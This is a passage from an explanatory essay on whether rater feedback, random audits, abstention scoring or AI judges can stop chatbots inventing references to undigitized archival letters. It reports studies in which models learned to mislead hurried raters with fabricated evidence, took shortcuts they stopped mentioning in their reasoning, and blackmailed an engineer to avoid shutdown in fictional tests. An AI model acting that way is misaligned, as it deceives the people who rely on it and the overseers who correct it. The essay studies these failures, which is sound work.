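| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, the raters were less accurate than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty do not explain the increase. The raters did not become lazier either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

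Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more plausible than the untrained version's, which was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case the trained version made up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests.

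When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment.

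### When the judge has no text

The models in this experiment are old and small, with about seven billion parameters each, but the way Wen and colleagues trained them is a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. The model that wrote the arguments received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The training also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

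Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward. They used a newer model, gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They conclude that the original results provide little evidence about how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, although they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to do so. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so their work does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the original models.

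For an archival claim, this fault in the experiment is the normal situation, because neither the chatbot nor the reward model has read Tarrant's letter. The most relevant result therefore comes from a further test, in which Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement had come from giving the text to the model and its judge together.

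Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and that no longer happened in that test. This is only mildly reassuring. With two possible answers, a model that guesses is right about half the time and can hardly do worse, so its accuracy would not show whether its arguments had become more persuasive. People would have had to rate the arguments to find that out.

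Unlike a chatbot asked about Tarrant, the models also could not abstain. They had to choose an answer and defend it, even when they had seen only a tenth of the passage.

### Do citations win votes?

An invented reference gives an answer a citation, which an abstention lacks. To find out how much citations matter to raters, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who had put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, including features of the answers such as length. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to compare each claim with the page cited for it.

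Voters favoured answers with more citations, and it made almost no difference whether those citations supported the claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two otherwise equal answers differed by one unit on the study's normalized scale, the one with more citations would win 57.1% of votes if the citations were supporting and 56.8% if they were irrelevant. Length had a somewhat larger coefficient, at 0.334, though it mattered only about half as much for simple factual questions.

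These are correlations, and the voters may partly have been rewarding answers that made more claims, which tend to contain more citations of both kinds. The voters were also members of the public judging answers to their own questions, without a rater's instructions. Still, they could have opened the links, and the result is what one would expect if few of them did.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment and recorded how often people looked at the citations. The 303 participants each asked a chatbot up to ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants saw relevant sources, while others saw sources chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

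Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. This count is generous, because holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Participants who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they already doubted it.

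The effect on trust was small. The number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in ratings, a figure calculated from the reported test. The test also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The evidence on random citations is mixed. Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that even random citations increased trust, but in their results, random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, and random citations that people had checked earned about as much as no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). A rater can easily see that a web address for a page about football doesn't match an answer about the moon, but can't see a mismatch like that in "Box 14, folder 6".

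### What researchers reward

Raters who know the subject and have the sources may judge differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two sets of ratings by researchers who compared answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited papers. The larger set, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. The smaller, ResearchQA, has 169 usable comparisons from a pool of 31 annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them.

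In SciArena, where researchers voted, an answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which its citations outnumbered its rival's. It rose by 1.8 points if the citations were spread over more varied sources. Length made no significant difference. The researchers seem more discerning than the public voters in Search Arena, who preferred more citations and longer answers, but expertise may not be the reason, because the two groups judged different questions and answers and the statistical models controlled for different things.

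The researchers in ResearchQA also preferred fewer and more varied citations. They marked answers down by 10.1 points per standard deviation when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list, which they could see without opening any papers. They also strongly preferred longer answers, by 21.4 points. Raters who had access to a source may not have used it, and neither dataset shows how many did.

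None of these studies randomly assigned which raters got the sources, and none compared raters given three minutes with raters given thirty. Wen and colleagues suggest studying raters of differing ability in later work. The best evidence on the effect of time is indirect. Hurried raters were wrong about 40% to 60% of the time on questions that people without a time limit had already settled.

Besides citations and length, assertiveness and sycophancy can sway raters. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers with either quality. Shapira and colleagues found that some public reward models also favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. Suppose a family historian asks what Tarrant reported about the smugglers. The answer with the invented letter fits the premise of the question, gives a date and a box number, and is worded confidently. The abstention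 is shorter, cites nothing and may disappoint the historian.

Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, labelled 6,000 sentences with people's preferences about citations and trained models to follow them. This training could help readers when the model has real sources to cite, but a model without them might learn to supply a made-up shelfmark where people expect a reference.

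### Real pages that don't support the claim

A rater in a hurry can see whether a link opens and whether the page is on the right subject. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a test of 14 language models that searched the web and wrote long reports with citations. The models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but every provider's results were weakest on whether the facts in the report matched the cited page. Searching more made this worse, while the links and their relevance stayed as good as before.

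Estimates of how often the citations fail vary with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks, in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On a newer benchmark drawn from real users' requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. That score comes from a grading rubric, so it doesn't mean 35% of the citations were false.

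At the first two rates, three to eleven citations in a 50-citation report would fail. Checking all 50 at one minute each would take 50 minutes, so a rater with three minutes could check three.

A rater who accepts only the citation directly after a claim would mark down some true claims. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), that citation supported the claim only 30% to 46% of the time. Many of the other claims were supported by a different page cited in the same answer, or by a search result that the answer never cited. For ChatGPT, claims with support elsewhere in the answer scored almost as high for factuality as those supported by the citation beside them (3.35 against 3.47).

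Wiki Education's staff found the same kind of error in most of the AI-written articles they reviewed, even though the tool could read the pages it was citing. For an undigitized record, the tool has at most a catalogue entry, so the failure rate would probably be higher. The rater's quick checks would catch no more than before.

### A penalty on the visible part

Raters can penalize only the faults they notice. An incident at Google shows what training can do under such a penalty, although it concerns a model's written reasoning, not claims about archives. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's safety work on that model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

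Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

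If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer used to calculate the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

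This was one small run. A model's reasoning also differs from its answers because it can reveal what the model is doing, whereas a chatbot that invents a letter may have no record of having done so. But the reward is similar in both cases. If raters penalize only references to boxes that don't exist, the model's claims about letters in real boxes could stay as unreliable as they were, or get worse.

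### How to test the archival case

These experiments are good evidence that people reward answers for looking well supported, and weaker evidence about how far training exploits this. None of them measured how often raters prefer an invented archival reference to an honest abstention, which is the number the Whitby calculation depends on. They also didn't test whether raters trust a box number as much as a web link. People may trust it less because they can't click on it, or more because it sounds like a historian's work.

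The other gap is that an experiment on hidden texts can't show what share of a chatbot's claims about unread records are false, though it can show how raters behave when they can't check. Wen and colleagues could count wrong answers because they had the passages and the correct answers, but nobody can count false claims about letters that nobody has read.

A direct test would therefore start in an archive, where researchers would choose ten boxes of letters that have never been online, photograph every page and have a specialist record what each letter contains. At 500 pages a box and £1.92 a page, the photographs would cost £9,600. Checking machine transcriptions at Transcribe Bentham's rate of 141 seconds a page would take about 196 hours, or £5,875 at £30 an hour. For roughly £15,500 in total, the researchers would know whether any given letter is in the boxes.

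Researchers would then ask a chatbot about real letters and about plausible ones that don't exist, and collect both answers that cite a folder and answers that abstain. Raters would be randomly assigned to four groups to compare the answers. One group would see only the answers, a second could search the archive's catalogue, a third would have ten minutes with photographs of the cited folder, and a fourth would see the specialist's finding. Each group would include both historians and ordinary raters, and half of each would have a "cannot tell" button.

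The last step would be to train a copy of the same model on each group's choices and question it about boxes not used in training. If approval rose without accuracy in the copies whose raters lacked the photographs, but both rose in the other copies, the missing evidence would be the likely cause. The researchers should count fabricated references, failed verifications and abstentions separately, since a model could reduce its fabricated references by increasing its failed verifications.

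The researchers would need about 86 independent ratings of false answers per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one in Wen and colleagues' study, from 41% to 65%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 2,100 per group. The researchers would also have to keep the photographs offline until the study ended, because a model trained on them might answer from memory.

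## Can checking a few claims keep a model honest about the rest?

Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns and rely on the risk of a penalty to keep taxpayers honest. A developer could treat archival claims the same way, by checking a random few in the archives and penalizing the false ones heavily enough to make up for those it misses. This approach assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim, and that a model responds to a penalty as a taxpayer would.

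### When a fabrication stops paying

Economists have worked on this problem since 1979, when Robert Townsend studied loans in which the lender has to pay to find out what the borrower earned. In 1987 Kim Border and Joel Sobel worked out payments and audit probabilities that would deter people from under-reporting their wealth. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) summarize this work on "costly verification" in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*.

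Suppose a fabricated reference receives a reward of 1 if nobody checks it and a penalty of F if somebody does, while an abstention receives 0. If the audit rate is a, the fabrication earns (1−a) − aF on average, which is negative when a is above 1/(1+F). With a penalty of 9, the developer has to audit more than 10% of claims. To audit only 1%, it needs a penalty above 99.

Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, derives the same threshold for people who exaggerate their claims on a limited fund. The threshold is the gain from lying divided by the sum of that gain and the sanction. As the sanction grows, the required audit rate approaches zero, so in theory a huge sanction could replace almost all the checking. Ertemel notes that institutions usually limit how large a sanction can be. A developer can set any penalty in a reward function, but large penalties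 cause other problems in training.

Even rare audits take a lot of work. Auditing 1% of a million claims at four hours each would take 40,000 hours, or nearly 27 working years at the 1,500 hours a year assumed earlier. At £30 an hour, it would cost £1.2 million. A large AI company could probably find the money more easily than archives could find the staff. The 10,000 checks would equal 12% of the off-site reference requests that the US National Archives fulfilled in 2024, and a 10% audit rate would require 100,000 checks, more than that year's total.

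### When the archive replies "not found"

Ertemel assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. An archivist who looks for Tarrant's letter is more likely to report that they couldn't find it than that it never existed, and the developer has to decide how to score that reply.

If the developer penalizes only proven falsehoods, most fabrications go unpunished. Suppose an audit can prove fabrication in 20% of cases, for example because the cited box doesn't exist. The developer then has to audit five times as many claims, or 50% of them with a penalty of 9. At that penalty, if audits proved fewer than 10% of fabrications, the model would still gain on average by fabricating, even if the developer audited every claim.

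If the developer instead treats every "not found" as false, it penalizes every fabrication it audits, but also some real letters. Suppose 10% of the real letters it audits are marked "not found" because of a wrong folder number or a missed page. The average reward for citing a real letter is then 1 − 0.1a(1+F), which is negative when a(1+F) is above 10. The average reward for fabricating one is negative when a(1+F) is above 1. At an audit rate of 10%, the penalty therefore has to be between 9 and 99. Above 99, the model would do better never to cite an undigitized record, even one it had good reason to think was real.

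Zumer and colleagues analyse a similar tension in bankruptcy. Courts deter false claims by demanding evidence and imposing penalties, but honest claimants must then also collect evidence and pay lawyers. If proving a true claim costs more than the claim would bring in, people claim less than they are owed.

### Why a model is not a taxpayer

During training, a penalty affects a model only through answers it has produced and someone has audited, whereas a taxpayer can read about the penalty for cheating and decide in advance not to.

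In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested a situation closer to the taxpayer's. One GPT-4.1 agent played a trader who proposed deals, and another played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader gained V when the manager approved a deal and lost L when an audit exposed a violation. When V was 2, L was 1 and 30% of proposals were audited, only 0.4% of the approved deals broke the rules. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that random audits deter deception.

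Their own formula suggests that the audits weren't what kept the agents honest. Ignoring the small cost of writing an explanation, misreporting is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches V/(V+L), which is two thirds here. Audits of 30% of proposals can't detect two thirds of the violations, so a calculating trader would have cheated. Bad approvals were also below 1% without audits. The agents probably behaved well for some other reason, such as their earlier training.

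When a developer trains on audits, rare and heavy penalties make the reward noisy. At the threshold, a fabrication earns 0 on average, and the variance of its reward equals the penalty, F. Moving from a 10% audit rate with a penalty of 9 to a 1% rate with a penalty of 99 raises the variance from 9 to 99. If the expected penalty stays the same, the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the audit rate.

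This removes most of the apparent saving from auditing less often. To estimate the average reward for fabricating with a standard error of 0.1, the developer needs 900 fabrications at a 10% audit rate and 9,900 at a 1% rate. That means 90 audits at the higher rate and 99 at the lower, so the lower rate spreads about the same number of audits over eleven times as many answers.

Some training methods also weaken a rare penalty. In GRPO, the algorithm that Bottman and Oblomkov used, a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four fabrications and four abstentions. At an audit rate of 1%, 96% of such groups contain no audited fabrication. Training reinforces fabrication in all of those groups, and only the other 4% can counteract it.

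Standard GRPO also divides the scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov left this step out of their main experiments and note that it moves the threshold. In the example, it limits how much the penalty can lower the scores. The four fabrications have a combined score of +4 if none is audited. If one fails an audit, the combined score can't fall below about −1.5, whether the penalty is 99 or a million. Training would still favor fabrication unless the developer audited about a quarter of the fabrications.

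Two rewards with the same average can also produce different models. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a checker, which rewarded a verdict only if the evidence was valid, with a lottery that gave rewards at random at the rate the starting model would have earned them. In one set of runs on logic puzzles, just below the threshold, all four models trained with the checker ended 68% to 85% honest, and all four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. Only the checker gave models more reward as their evidence improved. An archive check that often misses real letters would have some of the lottery's weakness, since a model that got better at recalling real references would earn little extra reward.

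The most practical idea from these experiments is to reward honesty heavily at first and less later. Bottman and Oblomkov cut the reward for honest verdicts once the model had become better at finding evidence. On harder puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same model trained with the smaller reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% at the end. A developer could similarly audit many claims early in training and fewer later, although nobody has tested whether cutting the audit rate works as well as cutting the reward.

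### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Chatbots often have good reason to abstain on archival questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, before any human feedback. The contents of a letter that a historian quoted in a single footnote are this kind of fact, and a letter that nobody has quoted doesn't appear in the training text at all.

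Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is t, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). A model with a probability c of being right then expects to earn

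c − (1−c) × t/(1−t),

which is positive exactly when c is above t. For a target of 50% the penalty is 1, and for 90% it is 9.

A high target also suppresses useful answers. If a model is right 70% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right, a 90% target makes it abstain on every question. A historian willing to follow up leads with a one in ten chance of being real would get none of them, though a library's reference staff might prefer that. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the use and the user, which is one reason they want the target stated in the question.

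Training experiments confirm that models can easily learn to abstain too often. *TruthRL* (2025) tested different rewards for abstaining and settled on zero, because a negative reward led to more false answers and a positive one led to too many abstentions. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a small model a fixed reward for answering "I don't know" to school maths problems, of which it could solve about 70%. Their rule predicts that abstaining will win out over answering once its reward is more than about 70% of the reward for a right answer. When they set the reward high enough, the model answered at most a fifth of the problems after training.

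*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty gives a model only one confidence threshold, and offers a method that lets one model follow different targets. This method would suit archives, where the historian and the reference desk could each set their own target.

All these methods need somebody to find the errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains models with explicit penalties for wrong answers, assumes that every question has a verifiable answer. If the developer audits only a fraction *a* of claims and treats the rest as correct, a false claim escapes the penalty with probability 1 − *a*. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model's confidence is above 1 − 1/(*a*(1 + *F*)), where *F* is the penalty for a wrong answer. If that threshold is zero or less, answering is always the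 better choice. The first two columns of results show the threshold for two penalties. The last column assumes that unaudited claims receive no reward.

| Audit rate | Penalty 9, unaudited claims earn 1 | Penalty 99, unaudited claims earn 1 | Penalty 9, unaudited claims earn 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
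| 1% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

With a penalty of 9 and an audit rate of 10% or less, the model does best by always answering, even if it has invented the letter. At an audit rate of 1%, the penalty would have to be 999 to restore the 90% target.

Giving no reward for unaudited claims is a much cheaper solution. An unaudited claim then earns the same as an abstention, so only audited claims affect the choice between making a claim and abstaining, and the target stays at 90% however few claims are audited. Recording "cannot tell" as a tie in the Whitby example worked for the same reason.

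A small bias elsewhere in the reward can defeat this solution. At an audit rate of 1% and a penalty of 9, a fabricated claim loses only 0.09 on average. If the reward model gives answers with citations a bonus larger than that, the model again gains by fabricating. In the Whitby example, raters who hadn't checked gave the invented letter an advantage of 0.85. If that advantage is on the same scale as the penalty, the developer would have to audit more than 9.4% of claims to outweigh it.

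### Paying raters to admit what they can't tell

A developer who wants ties recorded honestly needs raters to admit when they are guessing. Paying them for agreeing with each other, an approach called peer prediction, can have the opposite effect. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, illustrate this with students who grade each other's essays. If all the students grade by length, which they can see at a glance, they agree with each other and collect the reward without reading anything.

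Gao and colleagues prove that no general payment scheme based only on raters' reports can guarantee that careful, honest reporting is the best outcome for the raters as a group. Raters grading essays could agree with each other by basing their reports on length instead of quality, and raters checking archival claims could do the same with a box number.

Their alternative to peer prediction is to compare a random share of reports with a trusted evaluator's verdict, pay raters for agreeing with it, and pay a flat amount for the reports nobody checks. Each rater then does best by being careful, whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, adding any of the peer-prediction methods they examined to spot checks doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, even though the combination uses more information. Peer prediction has to overcome the raters' incentive to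 go along with a careless group, while the simpler scheme only has to make care worthwhile for one person.

The share of reports the developer has to check equals the cost of the rater's effort divided by the extra pay the rater can expect from that effort when a report is checked. Suppose a catalogue search costs a rater £15 in time and raises the expected bonus by £60 when an archivist checks the report. The developer then has to check 25% of the reports. If it checked only 2%, searching would have to raise the expected bonus on a checked report by £750.

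A bonus can't give the rater access to folder 6, however. It could persuade the rater to spend £24.92 on a catalogue search and page check, but the developer might as well order those directly. The scheme is more useful for getting raters to admit when they don't know. Suppose that, when the archive settles a comparison, a right choice earns the rater a bonus of 1, a wrong one costs 9 and "cannot tell" changes nothing. A rater who is right half the time loses 4 on average for each checked guess. Unchecked reports all earn the same flat amount, so guessing gains the rater nothing there, and even a low rate of random checks should make "cannot tell" the better choice.

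### Does honesty carry over to claims nobody checks?

Audits and abstention scoring would be much cheaper if a developer could use them on online documents and get the same honesty about undigitized ones. Researchers study a related problem called easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model learns from problems people can grade and then has to solve harder ones. The archival case is slightly different because the evidence about Tarrant's letter is out of reach, while the question itself is no harder to reason about.

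Some results suggest that a model can learn a general habit of abstaining. *TruthRL* trained a model on one set of questions and found that it also did well on three other sets and gave fewer false answers to maths problems. The paper suggests that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge rather than the patterns of one dataset. But the researchers could check the answers to all of those questions.

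The probabilities a model gives to its own words may also be a usable sign of its uncertainty. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared the average word probability in models' right and wrong answers. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher average 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then trained models to say "I'm not sure" when the average was low, without using any record of which answers were correct.

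This method needs no archive visit, so it is the most direct way to get a model to abstain on undigitized records. But even at the best of those figures, it ranks about one pair in seven in the wrong order, and the researchers calculated that figure on questions with known answers. The signal might work worse for shelfmarks, because "Box 14, folder 6" is such common phrasing that a model could give it a high probability without any record of the letter.

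*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most hopeful evidence about values rather than knowledge. Older Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas cut the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

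Training the model to advise users on their own dilemmas worked even better, although those conversations were quite unlike the test. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced about the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

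In the same experiments, training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer who trains a model on thousands of checkable citations may likewise get excellent references to online documents and no change elsewhere. The training might carry over better if it explained that a false reference matters because a reader may travel to Kew to look for the document.

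But none of these experiments tested facts that the model couldn't know. A model that has learned that blackmail is wrong can avoid it in any setting, but to avoid inventing Tarrant's letter, it also has to recognize that it has no good grounds for believing the letter exists. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that teaching new facts through chat-style answers can give a model the habit of making things up. If so, training a chatbot on correct answers from a newly scanned box could encourage it to invent the contents of the next one.

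*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that good behaviour can spread. The researchers had AI agents design training methods for ten known problems, including deception, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer audit conversations. The researchers chose problems with objective benchmarks partly because errors can go unnoticed when flawed human judgement decides what works, and archival claims are closer to that kind of task.

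Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more doubtful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods spread and others didn't, and it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a method has worked without testing it. Lindsey also reports growing concern that reading a model's written reasoning will reveal fewer problems, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

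If the developer audits only claims about online documents, a model that abstains whenever it is unsure would earn the same reward from the audits as one that abstains only when it is unsure about something online. The developer would find this difference hard to notice. A model can often tell which claims are archival, since they come with a box number instead of a web link. Earlier experiments found that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes its grader rewards, so a model could plausibly learn to abstain only when it is unsure about online documents.

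Which of the two habits a model learns may depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave identical alignment training to two models that had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave, and the models ended up with different values. Two chatbots with identical audit records on digitized sources could likewise behave differently when asked about Whitby. The developer can reduce this risk by including undigitized records in the random audits, despite the cost.

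### A test with records scanned later

Measuring how often a model fabricates takes far fewer audits than deterring fabrication. If 300 randomly chosen claims all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's claims would fail the same check, whether the model has made ten thousand claims or a million. At £24.92 per claim for a catalogue search and page check, the 300 audits cost £7,476. A larger experiment could show whether training on checkable claims had made the model honest, and it could use images that an archive already planned to make.

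The researchers would take a series of letters that an archive plans to scan and randomly choose which half of the boxes it scans first. Archives usually scan popular records first, but a random choice would give both halves the same kinds of letters, so they would differ only in when the evidence became available.

Once the first half was online, a developer would prepare four copies of the same model:

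- a copy with no extra training
- a copy trained with abstention scoring on claims about the first half
- a copy with the same training plus explanations of why false references do harm
- a copy with the same abstention training plus random audits of a few boxes in the second half, which the researchers would leave out of the final test

Before the archive scanned the second half, the researchers would turn off web access and ask every copy new questions about both halves. In half the questions about the unscanned boxes, they would mention that the images were about to go online. They would then publish a digital fingerprint of the answers, so that nobody could change them unnoticed, and wait for the scans.

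If a copy fabricated no more often about the second half than about the first, its honesty would have carried over to records that nobody could check when it answered. If it fabricated less when a question mentioned the coming images, its honesty would depend at least partly on expecting to be checked. The researchers would also have to include letters that historians had quoted in print, which the model might know, because otherwise a copy that always abstained would get a perfect score.

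The researchers would need about 266 questions in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in fabrication from 10% to 20%. Four copies and three kinds of question (first half, second half with the mention and second half without it) make twelve groups, or 3,192 answers. At ten minutes per answer, a specialist could check them all against the images in 532 hours, for about £16,000. Ordering a catalogue search and page check for each answer would cost nearly £80,000.

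The results would apply most directly to records that somebody intends to scan. To cover the rest, the researchers could add a few randomly chosen boxes from series that no archive plans to digitize, and photograph them after the model answers. At the price assumed earlier, each box would cost £960.

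## Can AI checkers or a demand for evidence replace the archive visit?

Random audits and experiments with newly scanned boxes require somebody to look at the paper records. Researchers have proposed other ways to supervise AI answers that seem to avoid this: AI judges, debates between AI systems, a rule that the model must supply its own evidence, and labels that send the most important claims to specialists. The question for each is how the contents of folder 6 would reach whoever decides about Tarrant's letter.

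### What an AI judge can catch without the letter

An AI judge is a language model that scores or criticizes another model's answer. If it can search the web, it can catch several kinds of bad archival reference without seeing any documents:

- a date that can't be right, such as 30 February or a day after the writer's death
- a shelfmark in a format that the archive doesn't use
- a box number higher than the last one in the catalogue
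- a clash with published work, such as a staff list that names somebody else as deputy collector

These checks take almost no effort, so a developer should run them, but an invented letter with a plausible date, attributed to a real box, passes them all.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much worse AI judges do when they can't see the source. They gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had labelled, with and without the source document. Their measure averages the share of bad claims that a judge flags and the share of good claims that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest and did hardly any better without the document. If the source were an unpublished letter, a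 judge would have even less background knowledge, so its score without the letter would probably be closer to 0.5.

Judges that can't see the source also miss false abstentions. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant answered that its sources didn't say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge without the sources would likewise find nothing wrong with "I cannot confirm any such letter," even if the letter had been published.

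Kumar and colleagues tried two substitutes for the source, and neither worked. Having the judge look for contradictions within the answer lowered the share of errors it found from 65% to 30%, because most of the answers were wrong but internally consistent. Giving it a similar document from a different question raised the number of false complaints per correct answer from 12.4 to 20.9. A judge that received folder 7 instead of folder 6 might also make more false complaints about correct answers.

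A judge's advice can also make answers worse. In an instruction-following test, when models revised their work after comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Models simply told to revise reached 87%. Answers also got worse in a question-answering test closer to the archival case, where the judge saw the question but not the source.

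### Why more judges don't help much

A developer could ask several AI judges and trust them when they agree. This works only if their mistakes are independent, but models learn from many of the same texts. If a popular history of Whitby wrongly says that the customs service dismissed Tarrant for bribery, every model that learned from it may accept a letter that fits the story.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

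k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Better models may still miss each other's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

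Choosing a second AI judge from a different developer helps only slightly. Suppose two judges each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ. They both accept a given false claim with probability p² + ρp(1−p). In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and still 8.9% across them.

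A second judge helps even less when neither judge can see the evidence. If each judge accepts 70% of invented letters, both accept 57% of them when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 54% when it is 0.26. Even if their errors were independent, both would accept 49%.

A developer can catch some of a judge's errors without visiting the archive by asking it about a claim and its opposite separately, for example "Tarrant reported a bribe" and "Tarrant never reported a bribe". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In tests on claims with known answers, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. The check missed the rest because a judge that accepts the false version and rejects the true one is as consistent as a judge that is right.

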